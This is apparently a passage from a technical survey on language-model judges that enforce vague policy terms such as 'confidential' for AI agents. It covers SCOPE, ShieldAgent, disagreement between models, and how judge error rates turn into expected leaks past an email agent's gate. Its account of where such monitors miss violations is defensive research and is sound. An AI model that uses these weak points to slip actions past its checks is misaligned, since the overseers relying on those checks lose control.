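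Synthesis methods of this kind normally use a sound solver to find counterexamples. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that using a strong model instead "sacrifices formal guarantees for applicability to policies no solver accepts". *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes its counterexamples from people who mark an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its predicates are ordinary program functions, such as a test for commands that delete files. It therefore doesn't need a model to find counterexamples or evaluate predicates, but it only works for conditions that somebody can program.

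### A counterexample that settles a vague phrase

In one of SCOPE's invented cases, the policy requires a customer-service agent to transfer a user to a human once the user has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A turn doesn't count toward the three if it adds information that "changes the situation".

In the invented case, a user asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The user then checks the tracking page, reports that somebody signed for the parcel, and asks for the refund again, then later asks a third time. The program's question excluded a turn with new information only if that information changed the user's basic need or the underlying problem, so all three turns count as raising the same problem. Under the label from the full policy, only two turns count, because the signature changes the situation from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

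I find both readings defensible. The policy's author may never have thought about disputed deliveries, and the strong model's decision now applies to every later version of the program. Hart would say this makes the rule's aim more definite than it was. For the email rule, the company's lawyers might prefer to make such decisions themselves.

### How accurate the SCOPE programs are

People labelled the test cases for SCOPE, which makes its accuracy easier to interpret than FormalJudge's. The four test sets are small, with 71 to 286 cases each. "Coaching" and "Escalation" are the two policies described above. In "Plan", a judge checks an agent's research plan within a very long record, and in "Tile-match", it identifies which on-screen items a user means. Scores are the share of correct answers, except in Tile-match, where they measure the overlap between the chosen items and the correct ones.

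| Model and method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, whole policy | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, best optimised prompt | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SCOPE program | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
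| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, whole policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Splitting the policy greatly improves the weakest model's accuracy. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a well-tuned prompt achieves most of the same gain, and on Coaching the search ended with a single predicate, so the policy was no longer split. Stronger models may therefore need splitting less for accuracy, but it still saves money. Mazza and Levi estimate that running their programs on an inexpensive model costs 9 to 47 times less than giving the whole policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model.

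They also repeated the search without the cases the teacher had invented. Accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.783 on Coaching, from 0.865 to 0.813 on Plan and from 0.782 to 0.744 on Tile-match. It did not measurably change on Escalation, the policy the blender case belongs to.

### Rewriting vague predicates in ShieldAgent

In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) try to remove vagueness before anyone judges a case. GPT-4o first extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. In a step called verifiability refinement, it then checks that an agent's observations or past actions can settle whether each predicate is true, and that the predicate is concrete, describes only one thing and accurately represents the intended condition. GPT-4o rewrites, splits or removes any predicate that fails.

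The system can start with the rules it estimates to be vaguest. It converts each predicate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the predicate's similarity to the k predicates most like it:

vagueness(p) = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest similarities between p and other predicates)

The idea is that useful predicates are distinctive. The score measures how much a predicate resembles its neighbours, not whether it has borderline cases, so "harmful" could score low simply because no other predicate in the policy is like it. As a further check, the team asked GPT-4o to rate the vagueness of the rules after each round.

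Their published example happens to concern confidentiality. The software company GitLab forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation. The extracted rule is:

(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬is_authorized_user) → ¬delete_data

Of the four forbidden actions, this rule covers only deletion, so a user who emails the data to a stranger doesn't break it. The predicate is_confidential_data has the description "The data is classified as confidential information". If "classified" means that the data carries a label, a program can check it, but the unlabelled note about a client's illness no longer counts as confidential. If it means that the data should carry a label, the description is circular and the model still has to judge the vague word "confidential".

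The prompt for the refinement step requires a predicate to be both concrete and accurate. These requirements conflict when a term is vague, because a concrete replacement adds a boundary that the original word did not have, and an accurate one has to keep the vagueness. GPT-4o's ratings cannot show whether a rule has become clearer or now covers less.

ShieldAgent's final verdict isn't strictly logical either. Each rule has a learned weight, and the weights of the rules that hold determine a probability P. The system allows an action if

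P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose an action breaks one rule with a weight of 0.2 and makes no other difference. The left side is then about −0.10, and a threshold of −0.2 would let the action through. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false blocks.

Tests of ShieldAgent give the clearest evidence that the method of combining answers matters. The tests used about 3,000 recorded runs whose labels people had reviewed, with unsafe behaviour from two sources.

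| Method | Accuracy | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy | 73.3% and 75.8% | 7.6% and 6.6% |
| GPT-4o checks every rule separately, and any violation counts | 82.0% and 81.6% | 18.1% and 15.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% and 91.7% | 5.6% and 4.0% |

Checking the rules separately improved accuracy but more than doubled the false alarms, because one mistaken answer was enough to flag a run. ShieldAgent avoided most of these false alarms while making about a third as many calls to GPT-4o. It also used specially trained models and other tools, so its weighting of the rules explains only part of the difference.

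### Stable verdicts and borderline cases

A judge should also give the same verdict when it sees the same case again. Mazza and Levi ran each system five times on Tile-match. With SCOPE programs on two inexpensive models, the verdict changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5, which both judged the whole policy. However, the inexpensive models ran with reasoning switched off, partly to keep their answers steady, while the other two reasoned at length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the stability comes from the smaller questions.

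Ordinary model judges also vary, by amounts that depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on which of two answers was better. Verdicts can still vary when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, is set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 comparisons ten times each at temperature zero and gave the same verdict every time on only 40 of them.

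Verdicts that change when a judge repeats a question tend to be close calls. The judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. Over five passes, about 3% of its verdicts on one collection changed, all on answers whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete reviews eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. For 43 of the other 69, its verdicts were split between claiming that the review was complete and merely failing to mention that it was not.

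The email company could run its judge five times on each of the 300 unapproved messages and send a person every message whose verdict changes. If the judge answers separate questions, the person can also see whether the answer about "published" or the one about "knows" changed. The company would miss these changes if it cached the first answers and reused them.

A stable, traceable verdict can still be wrong, though. A model that has misunderstood "confidential" can give the same wrong answer five times in a row. The experiments with split policies also provide little evidence about borderline cases. Zhou and colleagues used a majority vote, which turns a two-to-one split among their panel into a definite label. Chen and colleagues produced their unsafe runs by attacking an agent until it broke a chosen policy, which favours clear violations. SCOPE discards an invented case when its two labels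 differ, and those may be the cases on which the policy is unclear. To measure performance on borderline cases, researchers would need examples on which informed people disagree, with a record of how they divided.

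## Whether models agree on what a vague term covers

If the email company replaces its judge with a model from another supplier, different emails may go out even though nobody has edited the rule. How often this would happen depends on how much models agree on what a word like "confidential" covers.

### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict every time it judges the same case. Consistency, agreement with other models, agreement with people, and correctness are separate properties, and a judge can have one without the others.

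A model can apply a vague term consistently and still disagree with other models about what it covers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested a rule that a chatbot's response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Qwen2.5-32B gave almost the same verdicts whichever of twelve methods it was told to use to interpret the rule. Yet a panel of five models that included Qwen2.5-32B was not unanimous on 94% of the conversations.

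Models can also agree with each other but not with people. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people what percentage of its profits a car manufacturer should reasonably spend on additional safety features. The models' answers clustered around 5%, while people's median answer was 15%.

Finally, models can agree with people without being right. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compares the judgements of models and laypeople about negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced the lay pattern in all three areas, even where it conflicts with legal doctrine. If a model's task is to apply the law, its judgements in those cases are wrong even though most laypeople share them.

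The standard for a correct judgment therefore depends on the task. For the email rule, the standard is what the company means by "confidential", and that meaning may not settle borderline cases.

### Five models and 56 rules

The equality rule comes from an earlier version of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, from which He and colleagues adapted 56 rules. The original rules tell a model which of two responses to choose, so the team reworded each as a requirement that begins "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied, answering only yes or no. The team tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000.

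They measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, the entropy of their verdicts is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over the possible verdicts

When four judges answer yes and one answers no, this gives

D = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

When five judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the entropy is 0 if they all agree and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. The maximum is 1 bit, for an even split, which five judges cannot produce. A four-to-one vote for "yes" has the same entropy as a four-to-one vote for "no", so entropy can't be used to tell which verdict is right.

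For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel lacked consensus in more than half of the conversations. The equality rule had the highest rate, at 94%, followed by a rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at 86%. A rule on opposing torture and cruelty, at 24%, and one on respecting freedom of thought and religion, at 21%, were among those with the least disagreement.

Five tossed coins all land the same way in 2 of 32 cases, so they lack consensus 94% of the time, and their average entropy is 0.83 bits. The panel's average for the equality rule was 0.81 bits, so its members disagreed almost as much as they would have by chance. But Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts were steady, so it was hardly guessing.

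A likelier explanation is that the rule has two readings. A recipe for soup doesn't mention equality, so it fails if "recognize" means "acknowledge in words" and passes if the word only means "respect". If some models always use one reading and the rest use the other, the panel will split on nearly every ordinary conversation. The disagreement would then come from ambiguity rather than vagueness, so it would be easy to fix.

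On the torture and freedom rules, by contrast, the five models mostly agreed, but Qwen2.5-32B's own verdicts varied more than on almost any other rules when the team changed its method of reading. A company that tests only how much its own judge's verdicts vary will therefore learn little about whether another supplier's model would give the same verdicts.

### Prescribing a method of interpretation

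Courts limit disagreement between judges partly through shared methods of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted twelve of these from a handbook by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, and wrote them into the models' prompts. Under the "narrow" method, a model applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores the rule's purpose, while under the "broad" method it serves that purpose even where this departs from the text. Under "omitted case", the model does not stretch a rule to situations the rule does not address, and under "negative implication", it treats anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded.

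Models favour some readings of a vague term even when nobody tells them which to use. The team took the cases in which the narrow and broad methods led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though most leaned towards the narrow one on a few rules. A model asked only whether a message is confidential may therefore apply a broad reading that nobody at the company chose.

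The table gives the panel's average entropy in bits on the 5,000 conversations, first without a prescribed method and then with the methods that produced the least and the most disagreement.

| The response must … | No method | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three methods) |
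| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad; harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

"Surplus meaning" gives every word of a rule some effect, "harmonisation" makes its parts compatible, and "consistent usage" gives a repeated word the same meaning throughout.

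Most methods reduced disagreement, but no method was best for every rule. Negative implication reduced disagreement most for two of the rules and least for the one about assumptions. The "least disagreement" column slightly overstates the improvement, because the best of twelve methods was chosen using the same conversations on which it was measured. A lot of disagreement also remained. An average of 0.40 bits is what a panel would produce if it split four to one on 55% of conversations and agreed on the rest. This fits Hart's view that canons of interpretation reduce doubts without ending them.

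He and colleagues also argue that restricting the set of permitted methods can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, because there are fewer methods to choose from. This is false. Suppose that ten of the twelve methods lead to "confidential" for message 14 and two lead to "not confidential". The entropy is

−(10/12 × log₂ 10/12 + 2/12 × log₂ 2/12) ≈ 0.65 bits

If the company now permits only four methods, including both dissenting ones, the verdicts split two to two and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Permitting fewer methods does not necessarily reduce the number of different verdicts, since even two methods can split evenly.

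Their own results include examples. In one experiment they built up a set of methods one at a time, each time choosing the one that increased disagreement most. After about four methods, adding more often lowered the average entropy, so the smaller set had higher entropy than the larger one. In the table, the omitted-case method raised the entropy of the human-control rule from 0.64 to 0.67, although a difference that small could be chance. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that prescribed methods should reduce disagreement on average, which fits the data much better.

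The stronger claim holds in two special cases. If all the interpreters agree, any smaller group of them also agrees, and a single interpreter always has an entropy of zero. The company can therefore remove all measured disagreement by using one interpreter and storing its verdicts, even if those verdicts are random.

### Rewriting a rule until the verdicts agree

The other remedy He and colleagues tried was rewording the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B applied each one under all twelve methods. The experiment therefore measured how much one model's readings agreed with each other, not whether different models would agree. The team chose five rules on which those readings differed most.

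They compared two ways of searching for a wording. In one, the small model saw three difficult conversations, proposed ten revisions per round, and kept the revision with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The score for a revised rule c′ of an original rule c was

0.8 × (1 − average entropy under c′) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance between c and c′)

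where the edit distance measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term discourages the model from replacing the rule altogether.

The best revisions reduced the average entropy from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits on 5,000 new conversations, though the changes in wording look small. For example, one revision required a response only to avoid promoting or condoning torture, slavery and cruelty, rather than to "discourage and oppose" them.

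That small change reverses the verdict on many conversations. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule on a literal reading, but it plainly satisfies the revised one. The revision may well be closer to what Anthropic wanted. Even so, it turns a duty to speak against cruelty into a ban on supporting it. (In discussing this example, the team accidentally swaps the two versions and describes the revision as the stricter one.)

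Seven people compared the original and revised rules and scored each revision 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly, and 0 if they were unsure. The revised torture rule averaged 0.43, so most accepted it. They scored the revisions from the first search method much lower. One of these averaged −0.86 after it replaced a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity with a duty to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes safe behaviour.

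The song rule shows why agreement is a poor target on its own. Almost anyone can tell whether a response contains a song, so readers will agree on how to apply the rule, and nearly every response will fail it. The rule "Your response must contain at least one word" would produce even more agreement. Similarly, replacing "confidential" with "carries the label Confidential" would end most disagreement about the email rule. The edit-distance term is a weak protection against changes in meaning, because inserting "not" can reverse a rule's meaning while changing only a few characters.

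Comparing the texts of two rules also misses some changes in meaning. A stronger test would have people judge a set of conversations, including difficult ones, under the original rule, and then measure how many of those verdicts stay the same under the revised rule. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but does not guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

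### Three judges of OpenAI's Model Spec

The five models on that panel were fairly small and had to answer without explanation. Stronger models that reason first also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 5,000 responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge received the full document, a user's request and a response to it, reasoned about possible violations, and then labeled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

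Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two judges agreed on 72.3% of responses. The judges flagged 40% of responses on average, and two judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. So κ is (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

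The team made the requests hard by writing them to force a choice between two values, and ordinary requests would probably produce more agreement. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. The Model Spec calls for accuracy, and the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate that. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rated it noncompliant because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy.

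Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles and few from oversight. They consider such cases useful for finding where a specification needs a clearer definition or another example. When OpenAI's five models responded very differently to a request, the judges' majority vote flagged all five responses in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the models responded alike. The team attributes many of these failures to principles that conflict or leave too much room for interpretation.

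### Comparing models with people

Some American judges interpret a legal text by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models have learned from a very wide range of everyday writing.

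Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 138 invented insurance claims. For each claim, about 30 ordinary English speakers had answered whether the policy covered the loss. The team gave the claims to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in nine wordings. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

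Only 9 of the 2,070 model-claim combinations produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. This is a harsh test, since one of the wordings was a double negative, which people also find hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. Three of the other models each gave a single verdict for every claim under the simplest wording, regardless of its content.

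GPT-4's judgments were also closest to people's. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who considered a claim covered. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority on 83% of claims, while answering "covered" every time would have matched on 61%. It gave some of its wrong answers a high probability. For example, one policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and a sculptor's bathtub had cracked and leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people considered the claim covered.

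Newer models answer more consistently. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when allowed to reason, was fairly robust to changes in wording but still did not track people's answers well. Better reasoning may therefore make models consistent before it makes them agree with the public.

Researchers also hold different but compatible views of how good 83% is, because one view compares the model with perfect agreement and the other with what courts already achieve. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error in one case out of six too many for a court. They also report a study by Martínez, who compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on questions from real cases. GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 83% of the questions that had a clear one, and Martínez concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do.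 An email company would want both comparisons, because a model that misses one secret in six is a bad judge but may still be better than tired staff.

A majority verdict also doesn't show how widely people's views vary. Patel and colleagues asked about 25 quantities that the law leaves to a standard of reasonableness, and sampled each of 26 models 20 times per question. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. The models' answer to how much notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs was nearly always 24 hours, as if the law set a fixed period.

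One of the largest gaps between people and models was over how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, so the models may have reproduced that rule while people judged what seemed fair.

People's answers also vary by group. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and people with degrees. A company that chooses its judge for agreement with people is therefore also choosing which groups' answers the judge should match.

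### Comparing models with courts

Court decisions are a more authoritative standard for legal terms, but a model's answer can differ from a court's without being wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) evaluates GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It lists genuine ambiguity, missing context and subjectivity among the possible causes of a wrong prediction, and prioritizes sound legal reasoning over predicting the outcome.

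Earlier decisions can also guide a judge. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025), Luo and colleagues have a model summarise how Chinese courts have explained and applied a vague legal concept. The summary gives the concept's basic meaning, examples of cases that do and do not fall under it, and criteria for a judge's discretion. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the system performed about as well as human experts, though Luo and colleagues did not test whether changing the prompt affected its performance. The email company could keep a similar file of its lawyers' rulings, which would help with messages that resemble earlier ones, but much less with the first statistical model that an agent fits to client data.

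Some answers about contracts can be checked without relying on anyone's later opinion. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses a type of question where lawyers agree that the aim is to find the term the parties would have written. It compares interpreters' answers with the term the parties did write, and finds that interpreters can recover that term from the surrounding context. The company has no such hidden answer for "confidential", but it could create one by having its lawyers rule on a few hundred emails and keeping those rulings from the judge until the test is over.

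### When judges ought to disagree

People disagree about borderline cases, so a panel of models that never disagreed would misrepresent how people use a vague term. If ten experienced employees divide six to four on whether "profit is up by about a tenth" is confidential, a three-to-two split among five models describes the situation better than a unanimous verdict. Ni, Fan and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that variation in people's labels often carries information about how subjective a task is or how ambiguous an example is.

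*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) goes further and argues that when a court asks a model whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a park ban, the answer looks like a fact about English but favours one view of the ban's purpose. The other readings are lost, along with the public reasoning that makes a court's decision legitimate. Rewriting a rule so that all models agree on it could have the same effect.

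A grading experiment suggests that this happens in practice. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. The examiners and models agreed well where the regulations prescribed how to grade. Where the regulations were silent, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave grades at or near the majority's. Only one model came close to the minority reading, and it did so inconsistently. Anyone who picked a model as a judge for its agreement with the examiners would therefore get the majority reading without learning that another existed. Three examiners are too few to show how common each reading is among examiners.

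An enforcement system still has to send or hold each email. Even if both verdicts on a message are defensible, it is hard to justify sending it one day and holding it the next because the supplier updated a model. The company can choose a policy for disputed cases, such as referring them to a person, but it first has to identify them, which requires telling reasonable disagreement from error. Several kinds of evidence would help with this.

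The most direct way to judge a split between models is to compare it with a record of how informed people divide on each case. If 30 people all consider a message confidential and the models split three to two, some of the models are wrong. If the people also divide roughly three to two, the models' split may be appropriate. A match on any single message may also be a coincidence, so the comparison needs many messages.

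A second test is to change the wording of a question in a way that should not affect the answer. When Purushothama and colleagues asked one 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed that a claimant was covered, and then whether it agreed that the claimant was not covered, the share of claims it treated as covered shifted by 46 percentage points. Both questions require the same judgement about the same claim, so the shift cannot reflect reasonable disagreement about what the policy means.

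The company can also check the judges' reasons against the facts, as Yu and colleagues did when they separated a model's factual mistakes from differences over how to read a policy. If a judge lacks a fact, such as what "K-17" refers to, the company can give it to all the judges and repeat the test. If the judges then agree, the split came from missing information. If they still disagree, and informed people divide in the same way, the company probably needs to decide what its rule should cover.

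## How judging errors pass into the guarantee

Some of a judge's verdicts are mistakes that no informed reader would defend. The gate described earlier comes with a proof that no message the judge classifies as confidential leaves without approval. The company cares about messages that really are confidential, so the proof's usefulness depends on how often the judge is wrong.

### Counting leaks and false blocks

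Suppose the agent tries to send n = 10,000 messages that no manager has approved. Let p be the share of them that are confidential, and let b be the judge's false-pass rate, the share of confidential messages that it classifies as not confidential. The expected number of leaks is

n × p × b

With p = 2% and b = 1%, there are 200 confidential messages and the company should expect two leaks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

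1 − (1 − pb)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The judge can also be wrong about the other 9,800 messages. If it blocks 0.5% of them by mistake, that makes 49 false blocks.

| | Judge's verdict: confidential | Judge's verdict: not confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 200 confidential messages | 198 held | 2 leaked |
| 9,800 other messages | 49 held by mistake | 9,751 sent |

The judge classifies 99.5% of the messages correctly. But the email rule covers every message, so a single leak violates it. The rule written with J is certain to hold, while the rule the company had in mind has only a 14% chance of holding.

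Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably obeys the specification in the model will obey it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound shrinks quickly as n grows. For a 95% chance of no leak in 10,000 messages, the email judge would need a false-pass rate of about 0.026%, or one miss in 3,900 confidential messages.

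Whether the errors are independent affects the chance of a leak but not the expected number of leaks. If a judge has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the company's instructions and missing all 200 confidential messages, and otherwise misses none, the expected number of leaks is still two. The chance of any leak is then only 1%, but all 200 messages leak if it happens.

A stricter threshold would exchange leaks for false blocks, as it did in Anthropic's early classifier.

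### Negation reverses the dangerous error

Which error is dangerous depends on where a judged predicate stands in the formula. In the email rule, a wrong "no" for "confidential" causes a leak. If the author instead writes that unapproved messages must be harmless,

G((send(m) ∧ ¬harmless(m)) → approved(m))

then a wrong "yes" causes the leak. Anyone who adjusts a judge to answer "yes" when in doubt makes the first rule safer and the second more dangerous.

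The split definition from earlier contains both kinds of term:

confidential(m, r) = aboutClient(m) ∧ ¬published(m) ∧ ¬knows(r, m)

A secret gets out if the judge wrongly answers "no" to "aboutClient", or wrongly answers "yes" to "published" or "knows". If the judge abstains, a cautious program therefore has to assume that the message is about a client and that nobody has published it.

Splitting also changes how often each error occurs. If the judge answers each question wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, a confidential message passes with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so the company should expect six leaks instead of two. False blocks become rarer, because a message that is harmless for two reasons is blocked only if the judge makes two mistakes. Splitting the term reduces leaks here only if the error rate on each narrower question is below about a third of the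 rate on the original question.

Some specifications use the same term in both ways. For example, if a company requires the agent to encrypt confidential messages and to put all others in a public log, no adjustment of the judge is safe for both rules.

### Rules about sequences of events

An autonomous car has the same difficulty if it must stop for a pedestrian but must not stop for anything else. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to calculate the probability that such a car obeys its rules. They start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the car's classifier gives each label to each kind of object. The calculation has three steps:

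1. For every position and speed of the car, and every label the classifier might give, work out what the controller would do next.
2. Add up the probabilities of the labels that lead to the same next state. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.
3. Have a program called a probabilistic model checker compute the probability that the chain satisfies the temporal-logic formula.

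In their example, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The label "empty" makes the car speed up. If the car starts at its top speed of 10, it stops in time only if the first nine labels are "pedestrian" or "object" and the tenth is "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, but the correct value is 0.0895. With a classifier that is right two times in three, the car therefore stops less than one time in ten.

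Slower cars do better because they observe the pavement more times and can recover from a wrong label. Mistakenly holding an email can also be corrected, since a manager can still release it, but the agent cannot recall a message it has sent.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall. Recall is the share of pedestrians that it labels as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. With high recall and low precision, the car stopped more reliably for pedestrians but also stopped unnecessarily more often. With low recall and high precision, it failed to stop for pedestrians more often. They conclude that maximising either measure alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

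The method assumes that the confusion matrix is known and that the classifier's errors at different steps are independent. Independence may fail for a pedestrian in a costume, whom the classifier could mislabel at every step, so that ten classifications are no more reliable than one.

### Estimating the false-pass rate

To estimate b, the company can give the judge messages that its lawyers consider confidential and count how many pass. If the judge blocks all N of them, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the b for which

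(1 − b)ᴺ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/N. So about 3,000 independent forbidden cases without a miss support the claim that b is at most 0.1%. A single miss raises the number needed to about 4,700. Even at 0.1%, the company would have an 18% chance of at least one leak in its 10,000 messages.

Forbidden cases are also rare. If 2% of unapproved messages are confidential, the lawyers would have to read about 150,000 to find 3,000. They could write test messages themselves, but those may be easier for the judge to recognise than real ones. Rewording each of 100 secrets 30 times would produce 3,000 messages, but they would not be independent cases, because a judge that recognises one version of a secret will probably recognise most of the others.

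The estimate also depends on the labels. Suppose the judge passes 60 of the 3,000 messages, and the lawyers were divided on all 60. If these count as confidential, b is about 2%. If the company leaves them out, the judge makes no errors on the remaining 2,940, but the resulting bound doesn't cover borderline messages. The choice of labels changes the estimate by far more than 0.1%, and adding test cases won't remove the difference.

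A bound also applies only to messages like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without anyone having to intervene, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles (at 95% confidence, the limit is about three in a million). They warn that the failure rate might rise if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. The email agent's messages will also change whenever it gets a new client or task.

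In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a set of 15 software directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Part of that drop probably comes from fitting the instructions to the 15 directories, so a judge should be tested on cases that nobody used to improve it.

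### Correcting the total

A company that knows its judge's error rates can correct its statistics. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let f be the share of messages that the judge flags, q₁ the share of confidential messages that it flags, and q₀ the share of other messages that it passes. The true share of confidential messages is then

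θ = (f + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the judge flags 247 of 10,000 messages, q₀ is 0.995 and q₁ is 0.99. So θ = 0.0197/0.985, which is the correct 2%. Multiplying θ by the false-pass rate and the number of messages gives two expected leaks.

The correction adjusts the total but cannot identify the two messages. It is also sensitive to the value of q₀ when the term is rare. If q₀ were really 0.99, the same 247 flags would mean that only 1.5% of messages were confidential. Lee and colleagues therefore add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about the error rates as well as about the messages.

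Their estimate stays unbiased when the share of confidential messages changes, an advantage over several other methods. But it requires q₀ and q₁ to stay the same, and they may not if the new secrets are of a different kind. The judge might recognise tax records easily and miss merger plans. Changing the agent could also change these rates, because a different model writes differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the labels or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

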